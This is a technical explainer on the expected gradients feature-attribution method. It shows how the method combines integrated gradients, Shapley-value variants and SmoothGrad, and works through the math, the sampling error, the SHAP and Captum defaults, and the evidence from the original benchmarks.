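# Expected gradients: joining integrated gradients, SHAP and SmoothGrad, and the assumptions behind the formula

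## What do integrated gradients, SHAP and SmoothGrad each compute?

Expected gradients is a feature attribution method. It explains a single prediction of a neural network by giving each input, such as a pixel of an image or a measurement in a patient's record, a number for its share in the prediction. It combines integrated gradients, SHAP and SmoothGrad, three feature attribution methods from 2017. Each of the three computes an average, and expected gradients merges these averages into one expected value. It is called GradientExplainer in the shap library and GradientSHAP in the Captum library.

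Integrated gradients, SHAP and SmoothGrad address different problems. Integrated gradients and SHAP compare an input with different references, and SmoothGrad doesn't use a reference.

### Scores, features and baselines

A network that classifies images takes in a list of numbers, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), called features, and computes a score for each class. An explanation concerns one of these scores, called the model score, f(x). This score is usually the logit, the raw score of a class before the last step converts all the scores into probabilities. An attribution is a number for each feature, its share of the model score, which is negative if the feature lowers the score.

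In a linear model f(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ, using βᵢxᵢ as the contribution of feature i implicitly compares xᵢ with 0, so the attribution depends on how the feature happens to be coded. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a linear model that has gender among its features and whose output is explained for a man. If male is coded as 0, his gender gets an attribution of 0. If male is coded as 1 and the model is adjusted so that its outputs stay the same, the attribution becomes −10.

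An attribution needs a stated baseline x′, the reference input against which it explains the prediction for x. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. They make the baseline part of the definition of an attribution because, they argue, people who blame an outcome on a cause already have in mind a case without the cause. For image networks, they use a black image as the baseline.

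A deep network has no coefficients to read off, and the nearest substitute is the gradient, the list of partial derivatives ∂f/∂xᵢ. Each partial derivative is the rate at which the score changes when xᵢ changes slightly and the other features stay fixed. It equals βᵢ in a linear model but varies from input to input in a network. Standard training software computes it for all features in one backward pass, which takes little compute. Early attribution methods used the gradient at x in place of βᵢ, or the gradient times the feature value in place of βᵢxᵢ.

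### Why the gradient can miss an important feature

Sundararajan and colleagues give about the smallest counterexample there could be, a network with one input and one ReLU (a unit that computes max(0, z), so that positive numbers pass through and negative ones become zero):

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The score is 0 at x = 0, rises with slope 1 until x = 1, and stays at 1 after that. At the input x = 2 the function is flat, so the gradient is 0, and the gradient times the input is 2 × 0 = 0. But x is the only feature, and moving it from 0 to 2 raised the score from 0 to 1, so the right attribution can't be 0.

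This is called saturation, where a feature has a large effect over its whole range but almost none near the input. It can also happen in an image classifier. If a photograph contains far more evidence for a class than the score requires, slightly changing any one pixel barely changes the score, so the gradient is close to zero even on the pixels that produced the score. The gradient correctly measures the effect of tiny changes, but an attribution relative to a baseline concerns a large change.

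### Integrated gradients

The remedy of Sundararajan and colleagues is to collect gradients all the way from the baseline to the input. Draw a straight line from x′ to x. The point at fraction α of the way is x′ + α(x − x′), with α running from 0 to 1. The integrated gradient (IG) of feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

that is, the difference between input and baseline in that feature, times the average gradient along the line.

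For the saturated function with baseline 0 and input 2, the point at fraction α is 2α. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the line, where 2α is below 1, and 0 on the second half. The average gradient is therefore 1/2. The difference between input and baseline is 2, so the attribution is 2 × 1/2 = 1, which equals the whole change in the score.

A computer approximates the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points. With m = 5, the points are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. Two of the five gradients equal 1, so the attribution is 2 × 2/5 = 0.8 instead of 1. With m = 25, it is 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network they describe as highly nonlinear.

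How can one tell that five steps were too few without knowing the right answer? By a property called completeness: the attributions must add up to f(x) − f(x′). The proof is short, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field, lay it out in three steps. Watch only the score as a point travels along the line, and write it as a function of one variable, g(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′)). Then g(0) is the score of the baseline and g(1) is the score of the input. As α grows, each feature moves at the constant speed xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so by the chain rule

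g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

The integral of g′ from 0 to 1 equals g(1) − g(0), which is f(x) − f(x′), by the fundamental theorem of calculus. Integrating the sum term by term gives IG₁ + IG₂ + … + IGₙ, so this total also equals f(x) − f(x′). A kink at an isolated point of the line, like the one at x = 1 in the example, does not affect this result, because a single point adds nothing to an integral.

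Completeness makes each attribution a portion of a difference in score, so attributions can be meaningfully added together, unlike raw gradients. For a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target such as a protein, Sundararajan and colleagues could therefore say that pairs of atoms joined by a bond account for 46% of the score and all other pairs for −3%.

But completeness fixes only the sum of the attributions, and the split between features can still depend on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey show this with the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). With baseline (0, 0), both features equal α along the line. The gradient for x₁ is therefore x₂ = α, which averages 1/2, and the same holds for x₂, so the attributions are (1/2, 1/2). With baseline (1, 0), the first feature doesn't change, so the attributions are (0, 1), which also sum to 1.

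Even with the baseline fixed at (0, 0), the attributions depend on the path taken to (1, 1). Suppose x₁ goes from 0 to 1 first, while x₂ stays at 0. The product stays at 0, so x₁ gets an attribution of 0. Then x₂ goes from 0 to 1 and the score rises to 1, so x₂ gets all the attribution. In the opposite order, x₁ gets it all. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line by appealing to symmetry. Among attribution methods that follow a single path, it is the only one that always gives equal attributions to two features that play the same role in the function and have equal values in the input and in the baseline. They also note that economists already had this formula as a cost-sharing rule called the Aumann-Shapley value, which extends the older Shapley value to players who can participate partially. SHAP is built on the Shapley value, which averages over all the paths that change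 one feature at a time.

### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the rule in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of cooperation. There are n players, and for every group S of players (a coalition) there is a number v(S), what that group achieves without the others. Chen and colleagues picture a company in which v(S) is the profit on a day when exactly the employees in S come to work. If player i joins a group S, the profit changes by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), which is i's marginal contribution to S. It depends on who is there already. The Shapley value is the average of the marginal contribution over all orders in which the players can arrive:

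φᵢ = Σ over all S without i of ( |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

Here |S| is the number of players in S. The fraction with the factorials is the probability that, when the players arrive in random order, those before i are exactly the members of S.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), the paper that introduced SHAP, includes an example small enough to work by hand. A model computes a sickness score from two symptoms. The score is 5 if a patient has either fever or cough alone, 2 with both, and 0 with neither. For a patient with both, there are 2 points to divide between the symptoms. If fever is added first, it contributes 5 − 0 = 5, and cough then contributes 2 − 5 = −3. If cough is added first, the numbers swap. Averaging over the two orders gives each symptom (5 − 3)/2 = 1, and the two values add up to 2.

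The same paper describes a game with unequal players. Three men get 5, 4 and 0 answers right on a quiz, and the group wins one dollar for each right answer of its best member. The third man never raises the maximum, so he gets nothing. The second adds 4 dollars if he arrives before the first and nothing otherwise. Each case occurs in half of all orders, so he gets 2 dollars. The first adds 5 dollars if he arrives before the second and 1 dollar if he arrives after, so he gets the average, 3 dollars. The three shares add up to the 5 dollars the group wins.

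Shapley proved that averaging over orders is the only rule with four properties. The shares add up to the value of the full group (the counterpart of completeness). Interchangeable players get equal shares. A player who never changes the value gets zero. If a game is a weighted sum of two games, its shares are the same weighted sum of their shares. Sarpong and Commey sketch the proof, which uses simple games in which a team T earns 1 if all its members are present and 0 otherwise. The first three properties determine the shares in such a game, so team members split the 1 equally and outsiders get 0. Every game is a weighted sum of these team games, so the fourth property determines the shares in every game. The fever game, for instance, is 5 times the team game for fever alone, plus 5 times the one for cough alone, minus 8 times the one for the pair, so fever gets 5 − 8/2 = 1, as before.

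Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation because the formula sums over every coalition, and n players form 2ⁿ of them. Twenty players form about a million coalitions, and an image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features. Computing exact Shapley values for each pixel is therefore infeasible, which is a large part of the appeal of methods that approximate them with gradients.

### Three ways for a feature to be absent

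A more basic obstacle is that a feature can't simply be left out, the way an employee can stay home from the company. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) notes that most models require a value for every feature, so one needs a convention for removing information from them. For example, a network built for 10,000 pixels can't run on 9,999. One could train a separate network for every subset of features, as an early method did with linear regression models. But n features have 2ⁿ subsets, which makes this infeasible for networks, and the result would explain many other models besides the one in question.

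Let S be the set of present features, which keep their values from x. The absent features still need substitute values, and *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) defines three common conventions for choosing them.

The baseline Shapley value takes substitute feature values from one fixed baseline, x′, so v(S) is the model's score for an input with the values of x for the features in S and the values of x′ for the others.

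Interventional SHAP uses many baselines. It draws each baseline x′ at random from a background distribution D, usually a sample of the training data, forms the same hybrid input, and averages the score over the draws. The absent features take their values from x′, even if those values fit poorly with the present features. Because the Shapley formula is linear in v, computing a baseline Shapley value for each x′ and then averaging gives the same result.

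Conditional SHAP chooses values for the absent features that are consistent with the present ones. It defines v(S) as the expected score over only those inputs that match x on the features in S, or E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. For example, if a patient's weight is present and the body mass index is absent, the substitute values for the index come from people of the same weight.

Some papers refer to interventional SHAP as marginal or random-baseline Shapley, and to conditional SHAP as observational Shapley. The word "interventional" refers to a causal reading in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019), in which someone sets some of the program's inputs while the others keep their usual distribution. Because the intervention is only on the program's inputs, it doesn't show what would happen if a patient's weight actually changed.

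Janzing and colleagues also give an example in which the definitions give different results. The model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, so it ignores the second feature. In the data, the two features are always equal, and each value, 0 or 1, has probability 1/2. The input is (1, 1), for which the score is 1.

| Definition of absence | v(neither) | v(only x₁) | v(only x₂) | v(both) | Attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
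| One baseline, (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | (1, 0) |
| Interventional | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | (1/2, 0) |
| Conditional | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | (1/4, 1/4) |

The column for x₂ alone is where the last two rows part. In the interventional row, x₂ = 1 and x₁ takes its usual values, 0 or 1 with equal chance, which makes 1/2 on average. In the conditional row, knowing that x₂ = 1 means knowing that x₁ = 1 too, so the expected score is 1. The second feature thus gets a quarter of a point from a model that never reads it. (The interventional row is also the average of two baseline cases, as it should be: baseline (0, 0) gives (1, 0), baseline (1, 1) gives (0, 0), and the mean is (1/2, 0).)

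Researchers disagree about whether that quarter of a point is a mistake or useful information. All three rows are correct Shapley values, each for a different game.

### What the SHAP paper defines and what it computes

SHAP is short for SHapley Additive exPlanations. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values as the Shapley values of a conditional expectation, so their definition is conditional SHAP. Then, to get something a computer can evaluate, they simplify v(S) twice:

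1. The starting point is the expected score over the absent features, given the present ones.
2. If the features are independent, the condition makes no difference, and one can average over the absent features on their own.
3. If the model is linear as well, the average of the scores equals the score of the average, and one can simply insert the mean of each absent feature.

Line 2 is interventional SHAP. Line 3 is again a baseline Shapley value, with the average input as the baseline. Lundberg and Lee present independence and linearity as optional assumptions that simplify the computation, but their approximations start from line 2 or line 3. The 2017 paper therefore defines conditional SHAP but in practice computes interventional SHAP or a further simplification of it. Janzing and colleagues, and Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, also note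 that it proposes the conditional expectation and approximates it by the unconditional one.

This is because estimating a conditional expectation from data requires examples that match x on the present features, and there are hardly ever enough. The 2022 survey of algorithms gives the example of a height of 5.879 feet. Very few people in any dataset have exactly that height, so the estimate is an average over a handful of cases or over the explained person alone. Getting around this requires extra assumptions about the data or an extra model. The other two conventions need only the original model, run on hybrid inputs, and *InstaSHAP* (2025) gives this as the reason they have historically been the easiest to use.

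The phrase "approximates SHAP values" is therefore ambiguous. It could mean close to the definition in line 1 or close to the quantity in line 2, and these can be far apart when features are dependent, as the quarter of a point shows.

### SmoothGrad

The third method has nothing to do with games or baselines. It came out of a complaint about pictures.

In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) use the term sensitivity map for an image that shows the gradient of a class score at every pixel, bright where the gradient is large. For a photograph of a gazelle, the bright pixels gather roughly around the animal, but the map is also full of specks that look random to a human eye. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledge that the network may really depend on these scattered pixels. But they conjecture that the specks mostly come from meaningless fluctuations in the derivative at very small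 scales, which occur because ordinary training doesn't require it to vary smoothly.

They support it with a small experiment. They started from one image and moved a short way in a random direction. A person can't tell the first image from the last, and the network classified every image on the way correctly, but the partial derivatives for a single pixel changed strongly from one end to the other.

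For example, let f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x). On an ordinary plot, this looks like a straight line with slope 1, because the sine term adds or subtracts at most 0.01. But its derivative, 1 + 10 cos(1000x), swings between −9 and 11. The gradient at a single point is therefore nearly useless for describing the function, while the average gradient over a small neighbourhood is close to 1.

SmoothGrad computes such an average. Add Gaussian noise to the input (random numbers from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, independently for each feature), take the gradient there, repeat m times with fresh noise, and average:

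SmoothGradᵢ(x) = (1/m) × Σₖ ∂f(x + εₖ)/∂xᵢ, with each εₖ a fresh draw of noise

For photographs, Smilkov and colleagues recommend a σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and they saw little change beyond 50 samples. They chose these settings by eye. They also judged the method by eye, on a random sample of 200 images, because no correct map exists to compare with. SmoothGrad produces cleaner maps, as intended. In 2017 it was a conjecture that cleaner maps also describe the network more accurately, and the maps alone can't establish this.

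The formula above averages signed gradients, so a derivative that is +1 in half of the noisy copies and −1 in the other half averages to 0. Sarpong and Commey write SmoothGrad with absolute values inside the average, which would give 1 in that case. The 2017 formula has no absolute values. SmoothGrad's inventors used them only for display, on photographs where they found that this made the pictures clearer.

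SmoothGrad doesn't fix saturation, at least with noise of the usual size. In the earlier example, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) at x = 2, the plain gradient is 0. If σ is 0.4, which is 20% of the distance from 0 to 2, a noisy copy lands on the sloping part only when the noise is below −1, which happens about 6 times in 1,000. The average gradient is then about 0.006, so the feature still looks irrelevant. SmoothGrad's values also have no meaningful sum, because they are slopes and there is no baseline to define a difference in score that they could divide. Integrated gradients handles the flat stretch, but it follows only a single line, and the function may fluctuate all along it. Smilkov and colleagues already tried combining the two methods, by computing integrated gradients for many noisy copies of an image and averaging the maps.

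The table sets out the averages side by side, with the three versions of the Shapley value on separate rows.

| Method | Quantity it averages | What the average runs over | Reference it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | gradients, times the difference between input and baseline | points on the straight line from baseline to input | one baseline x′ |
| Baseline Shapley value | marginal contributions | orders in which the features join | one baseline x′ |
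| Interventional SHAP | marginal contributions | orders, and baselines from D | a background distribution D |
| Conditional SHAP | marginal contributions | orders, and values of the absent features that fit the present ones | the joint distribution of the features |
| SmoothGrad | gradients | copies of the input with Gaussian noise | none, only a noise level σ |

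## How are the three joined into one expected value?

Integrated gradients leaves the choice of baseline to the user, and every choice has a cost. Because the formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, a feature with the same value in the input and in the baseline gets an attribution of 0, whatever the network does with it. With a black image as the baseline, this happens to every black pixel, so an explanation of why a network recognises a black cat would leave out the blackest parts of its fur. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, avoid the choice by averaging integrated gradients over many baselines, which they draw from the training data. They call the result expected gradients. (The journal version of the paper followed in 2021.)

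### From two integrals to one average

Write IGᵢ(x, x′) for the integrated gradient of feature i with baseline x′, and p(x′) for the probability density of the background distribution D. The average over baselines is

EGᵢ(x) = ∫ IGᵢ(x, x′) p(x′) dx′

Inserting the definition of integrated gradients puts one integral inside another:

EGᵢ(x) = ∫ ( (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα ) p(x′) dx′

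The outer integral is an average over baselines. The inner one is an average too, because a uniform random number α between 0 and 1 has density 1 on that interval, so integrating over α is the same as averaging over random values of α. The difference xᵢ − x′ᵢ doesn't depend on α and can move inside. The two averages then merge into one expected value:

EGᵢ(x) = E[ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ ]

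where x′ is a random draw from D and α is an independent, uniform draw from (0, 1).

Every step of this derivation is exact. SHAP's project page and Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions* both list the conditions that the model is linear between the baseline and the input and that the features are independent. These conditions affect only whether the result also approximates SHAP values.

Expected gradients keeps the completeness property of integrated gradients. For each baseline x′, the attributions sum to f(x) − f(x′), so after averaging over baselines they sum to f(x) − E f(x′), the input's score minus the average score over the background. The formula uses the straight-line path and gradients from integrated gradients and the background distribution from interventional SHAP, but not SHAP's coalitions of features.

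### The algorithm, with two baselines worked by hand

An expected value can be estimated by sampling. Leaving noise aside for now, the procedure for an input x is:

1. Draw a baseline x′ at random from the background data.
2. Draw a random number α between 0 and 1.
3. Form the point x′ + α(x − x′), which lies on the line from baseline to input.
4. Compute the gradient of the score at that point.
5. Multiply each partial derivative by xᵢ − x′ᵢ.
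6. Repeat this K times and average the products.

For the product function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), integrated gradients gave (1/2, 1/2) with the baseline (0, 0) and (0, 1) with the baseline (1, 0). If the background consists of these two baselines, each with probability 1/2, the expected gradients are the mean of the two results, (1/4, 3/4). They sum to 1, as they should, because f is 1 at the input and 0 at both baselines.

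Sampling gets there more slowly. The gradient of x₁x₂ is (x₂, x₁), and five draws might look like this:

| Draw | Baseline | α | Point on the line | Gradient there | Gradient times difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | 0.3 | (0.3, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.3) |
| 2 | (1, 0) | 0.8 | (1, 0.8) | (0.8, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 0.9 | (0.9, 0.9) | (0.9, 0.9) | (0.9, 0.9) |
| 4 | (0, 0) | 0.6 | (0.6, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.6) |
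| 5 | (1, 0) | 0.1 | (1, 0.1) | (0.1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Mean | | | | | (0.36, 0.76) |

The estimates are off by 0.11 and 0.01, and they sum to 1.12 instead of 1. Completeness holds exactly for the expected value but only approximately for a finite number of draws.

### Why one point per baseline is enough

Expected gradients can use a single point on each line, where integrated gradients needs 20 to 300, because its estimate is unbiased. This means that its errors average out to zero over repeated runs. For a given baseline, averaging over α gives the integrated gradient for that baseline, and averaging those integrated gradients over baselines gives the expected gradient. So each single draw has the right expected value, and so does the mean of any number of draws.

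The saturated function from before, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) with baseline 0 and input 2, shows how random sampling differs from a fixed grid. Five evenly spaced points always give 0.8 instead of 1. A single random point gives 2 if it lands on the sloping half of the line and 0 if it lands on the flat half, so the average is exactly 1, although neither value is close to it.

Sampling is also cheaper. With 1,000 baselines and 20 to 300 points on each line, full integrals would take 20,000 to 300,000 gradients to explain one prediction. One could of course use fewer baselines and integrate carefully for each, but this turns out to be a poor use of the same number of gradients. Suppose one draws B baselines and m random points on each line, K = Bm gradients in all. Let V be the variance of the integrated gradient from one baseline to another, and W the average variance of the products along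 a single line. The variance of the estimate is then

V/B + W/(Bm) = (mV + W)/K

For a fixed K, this is smallest at m = 1, because extra points on the same line reduce only the second kind of variation, while a new baseline reduces both.

In the example with two baselines, V is 1/16 and W is 1/24. Spending 200 gradients on 200 separate draws gives a typical error of 0.023. Spending them on 10 random baselines with 20 points each gives 0.080, and even perfect integrals for those 10 baselines would leave 0.079. (With only two baselines in the background, nobody would need to sample at all, since two integrals give the exact answer. The argument matters when there are thousands.)

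### Two hundred draws or five

The typical error of an average of K independent draws is the standard error, s/√K, where s is the standard deviation of the products being averaged. Because s differs from feature to feature, so does the error. Halving the error takes four times as many draws.

Of the two main libraries, SHAP takes 200 draws by default (in GradientExplainer) and Captum takes 5 (in GradientShap). At these defaults, Captum's standard error is √(200/5), or about 6.3, times as large for the same model, input and background. In the hand-worked example, s is √(5/48), or about 0.32, for both features. With 200 draws, the attribution of 1/4 has a standard error of 0.023. With 5 draws, the standard error is 0.14, more than half the attribution itself, and in one run out of 32 all five draws use the baseline (1, 0), which gives the first feature an attribution of exactly 0.

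Erion and colleagues used a synthetic dataset with 60 features and 1,000 samples to test how many draws are enough. They computed attributions with all 1,000 samples as background, then measured how far the attributions from fewer draws differed from these. The values had settled by 100 to 200 draws, so they used 200 in their benchmarks. This is a reasonable basis for a default on similar data, but not for a deep image network, where the gradient may vary much more along a line and s may be much larger relative to the attribution of any one pixel. A simple check is to repeat the explanation with another random seed, which SHAP lets the user set, and see what changes.

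More draws also don't make up for a small background dataset. If a user supplies 100 images, the estimate approaches the average over those 100 images as K grows, so anything unusual about them still affects the result.

### Adding the noise

SmoothGrad is an average over random draws as well, so its Gaussian noise ε can go into the same formula, by replacing x with x + ε throughout:

E[ (xᵢ + εᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x + ε − x′))/∂xᵢ ]

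Each draw now consists of a random baseline, a random position on the line, and random noise with standard deviation σ for every feature. Before step 3, the algorithm now also makes a noisy copy of x and uses it in place of x from there on. The line runs from the baseline to the noisy copy, so the point at position α contains α times the noise, from none at the baseline to all of it at the noisy copy.

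Local smoothing, the third ingredient, isn't in Erion and colleagues' formula, which has no noise term. It comes from the SHAP software, whose project page lists it as one of the things the method allows.

The noise changes what the attributions add up to. For one baseline and one noisy copy, the calculation is ordinary integrated gradients from x′ to x + ε, so the attributions sum to f(x + ε) − f(x′). Averaging over both gives

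E f(x + ε) − E f(x′)

which in general differs from f(x) − E f(x′). The saturated function shows by how much. At the input x = 1, right at the kink, the score is 1, and with baseline 0 and no noise the attribution is 1. Noise that moves the input up leaves the score at 1, while noise that moves it down lowers the score by the same amount. On average the score falls by about 0.4σ, so with σ = 0.5 the attribution is 0.8. At x = 2, noise of this size hardly ever reaches the slope, and the attribution stays very close to 1. The gap depends on how the function bends within reach of the noise, and it vanishes if the function is linear there.

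For a linear function, the noise doesn't change the expected value, but it makes the estimate less precise. If feature i has the coefficient βᵢ, each draw gains a random term βᵢεᵢ, which averages to zero but adds |βᵢ|σ/√K to the standard error if nothing else varies. A user who turns on the noise should therefore also increase the number of draws.

### What the two libraries run

The code follows the formula closely. *背景知识* ("Background knowledge"), a Chinese-language blog post, reproduces the loop from SHAP's TensorFlow version. The loop adds noise to the input, then uses the noisy input both to form the point on the line and to compute the difference from the baseline. Captum's code does the same in two layers. An outer routine, NoiseTunnel, makes the noisy copies and draws a baseline for each. An inner routine picks one random position per copy, computes the gradient there and multiplies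 it by the noisy input minus the baseline.

The products sum to a difference of two scores because the noisy input x + ε appears both in the input difference and as the end of the line. If the input difference were xᵢ − x′ᵢ instead, the products would no longer describe movement along that line, and they wouldn't have this sum.

| | SHAP, GradientExplainer | Captum, GradientShap |
|---|---|---|
| Default number of draws | 200 (nsamples) | 5 (n_samples) |
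| Default noise σ | 0 (local_smoothing) | 0.0 (stdevs) |
| Where the noisy input enters | line and difference | line and difference |
| Standard error for the attribution of 1/4 in the example | 0.023 | 0.14 |

The noise is off by default in both Captum and SHAP, which is easy to miss. Captum's description of GradientShap includes adding white noise to every input sample, but the default standard deviation is 0.0, so the noisy copies are all identical to the input. Captum's NoiseTunnel has a default of 1.0 when used on its own, but GradientShap overrides this with 0.0. SHAP's notebook *Explain an Intermediate Layer of VGG16 on ImageNet* first runs without smoothing, then presents it as an option that can produce smoother attributions. A paper that reports GradientSHAP results with default settings has therefore used integrated gradients and SHAP, but not SmoothGrad.

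An example in Captum's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch* turns on the noise, with σ = 0.09 and four draws. Its ten baselines are random points with values around 0.001, so they are nearly identical. The result is close to integrated gradients with a zero baseline, estimated from four noisy gradients. For a linear model, the noise alone would contribute 0.09/√4 = 0.045 times the coefficient to the standard error.

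GradientShap has another option, multiply_by_inputs, which is on by default. Turning it off drops the difference xᵢ − x′ᵢ and returns only the average gradient, so completeness no longer applies.

Captum can also return a convergence delta, which measures how far the attributions are from completeness. It calculates one delta for each noisy copy by comparing the sum of that copy's products with the difference between the scores of the copy and its baseline. With five draws, the user gets five deltas per input. These deltas can mislead in two ways.

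The individual deltas needn't be small, even when the method works correctly. In the hand-worked table, the products of draw 1 sum to 0.6 and the score difference is 1, so the delta is −0.4. The deltas are 0.8 for draw 3, 0.2 for draw 4 and zero for the other two. Only the mean delta has to approach zero as K grows. Here it is 0.12, the same excess as in the sum of 1.12.

Second, the check compares the attributions with the noisy copies' scores, not with f(x). In the saturated example with σ = 0.5, the mean delta would approach zero with enough draws, even though the attribution would approach 0.8 and the actual difference in score was 1. Detecting that discrepancy requires comparing f(x) with the average score of the noisy copies.

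### How strong is the evidence for the method?

Erion and colleagues compared expected gradients with integrated gradients, plain gradients and random attributions on synthetic data. The dataset has 60 features, some in groups of three with a correlation of 0.99, and the label is a linear function of the features. They trained on 900 samples and tested on 100, and scored each method on 18 metrics from the SHAP software.

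Each metric masks features in an order set by the attributions and records how the model's output changes. One, for example, replaces features with their mean, starting with those that supposedly raise the output least, and measures the area under the curve of the output. If the attributions are good, the features that raise the output most stay in longest and the area is large. The metrics differ in whether the most important features are kept longest or masked first, whether the ranking uses positive, negative or absolute attributions, and whether a masked feature is replaced with its mean, a resampled value or an imputed one, which gives 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 metrics. A higher score is better on every metric.

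| Metric | Expected gradients | Integrated gradients | Gradients | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep positive, mean | 3.731 | 3.667 | 0.096 | 0.033 |
| Remove absolute, impute | 0.880 | 0.822 | 0.616 | 0.275 |
| Keep absolute, impute | 0.919 | 0.920 | 0.887 | 0.715 |

Expected gradients came first on 17 of the 18 metrics and lost the other, in the last row, by 0.001. The first row shows a typical lead over integrated gradients, under 2%, and the second row shows the largest relative lead, about 7%. Both methods are far ahead of plain gradients on most metrics.

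Erion and colleagues call the advantage significant, with p = 7.2 × 10⁻⁵ from a binomial test. This is the probability of getting at least 17 heads in 18 independent tosses of a fair coin, which is (18 + 1)/2¹⁸ because there are 18 ways to get exactly 17 heads and one way to get 18. But the 18 metrics are not independent, because they are all computed from the same attributions of the same model on the same test samples, and many of them differ only in how they fill in a masked feature. A small advantage on one, real or accidental, will usually appear on several others. If all 18 always agreed, the result would amount to a single toss, with p = 1/2. The correct p-value is somewhere between these two, and repeating the experiment on newly generated datasets would have been a better test. The binomial test also counts only wins, so a lead of 0.001 counts as much as a lead of 0.16.

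A second dataset in the supplement has independent features and, again, a linear label. Erion and colleagues report that expected gradients scored best on every metric, though integrated gradients matched it to three decimals on two of them. Large differences would be surprising on such data, because for an exactly linear model, expected gradients gives βᵢ times the difference between xᵢ and the background mean, and integrated gradients gives the same result if its baseline is that mean. The benchmark supports the claim that averaging over baselines does no harm on simple tabular data, but it provides little evidence about whether averaging gives better explanations of deep networks.

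### One draw per training step

Erion and colleagues wanted to explain finished models and also to train networks whose attributions have some desired property, such as similar values for neighbouring pixels. To do this training, they add a penalty on the attributions, called an attribution prior, to the usual loss. This requires computing new attributions at every training step. Erion and colleagues cite a finding that training with integrated gradients can take up to 30 times as long as normal.

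Expected gradients takes little enough computation to use during training, because each step needs only a single draw per input. The baseline can be another example from the same batch, so the computer doesn't have to load extra data, and the step needs only one additional gradient call. Over a full pass through the training data, every example serves as a baseline.

Erion and colleagues used this method to train a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, penalising differences between the attributions of neighbouring pixels. The network was more than twice as accurate on very noisy images as one trained without the penalty, but accuracy on clean images fell from 0.93 to 0.85. When they allowed clean accuracy to fall by at most about 1%, robustness to noise improved modestly, as it did for a network with the same penalty on plain gradients.

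The expected gradients paper explains the success of a single draw by averaging over many training samples. This is plausible but not exact, because the penalty isn't linear in the attributions. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have equal expected gradients, but in single draws their attributions differ by +1 half the time and −1 the other half. A penalty on the absolute difference should be 0, but it averages 1 over single draws. Training with one draw therefore also penalises variation between baselines and along the line from baseline to input, which may well be useful but isn't the stated goal.

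One draw per example can be enough in training but may be too few to explain a single prediction. Training combines tens of thousands of draws over a pass through the data, while an explanation of one image uses only the K draws for that image. In the example with two baselines, a single draw has a standard error of 0.32, which is larger than the attribution of 1/4 that it estimates.

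## Which earlier methods does the formula contain, and what does the noise add?

With noise included, each draw of expected gradients produces the product

(xᵢ + εᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x + ε − x′))/∂xᵢ

and the attribution is the average of these products. In principle, a user could change four settings: the distribution of the baseline x′, the position α on the line, the noise level σ, and whether to multiply the gradient by the difference in front of it. Several older methods correspond to particular choices.

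| Method | Baseline x′ | Position α | Noise σ | Multiply by the difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | no effect | always 1 | 0 | no |
| SmoothGrad | no effect | always 1 | above 0 | no |
| Gradient times input | always 0 | always 1 | 0 | yes |
| Integrated gradients | one fixed x′ | uniform on (0, 1) | 0 | yes |
| Integrated gradients averaged over noisy inputs | one fixed x′ | uniform on (0, 1) | above 0 | yes |
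| Expected gradients | draws from D | uniform on (0, 1) | 0 | yes |
| GradientSHAP with noise | draws from D | uniform on (0, 1) | above 0 | yes |

The formula gives integrated gradients when the user supplies a single baseline and adds no noise. With noise, it becomes the combination of integrated gradients and SmoothGrad that Smilkov and colleagues tried in 2017.

The formula reduces to SmoothGrad only if the multiplier is removed and α = 1 in every draw, so that the baseline cancels out of x′ + α(x + ε − x′) and leaves x + ε. The SHAP library and Captum both draw α at random and have no option to fix it. The closest setup in Captum is to switch off multiply_by_inputs and supply x itself as the only baseline. The gradient is then taken at x + αε, so the noise level varies from draw to draw between 0 and σ. GradientSHAP therefore uses SmoothGrad's noise but cannot reproduce its result, although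 the documentation lists SmoothGrad as an ingredient.

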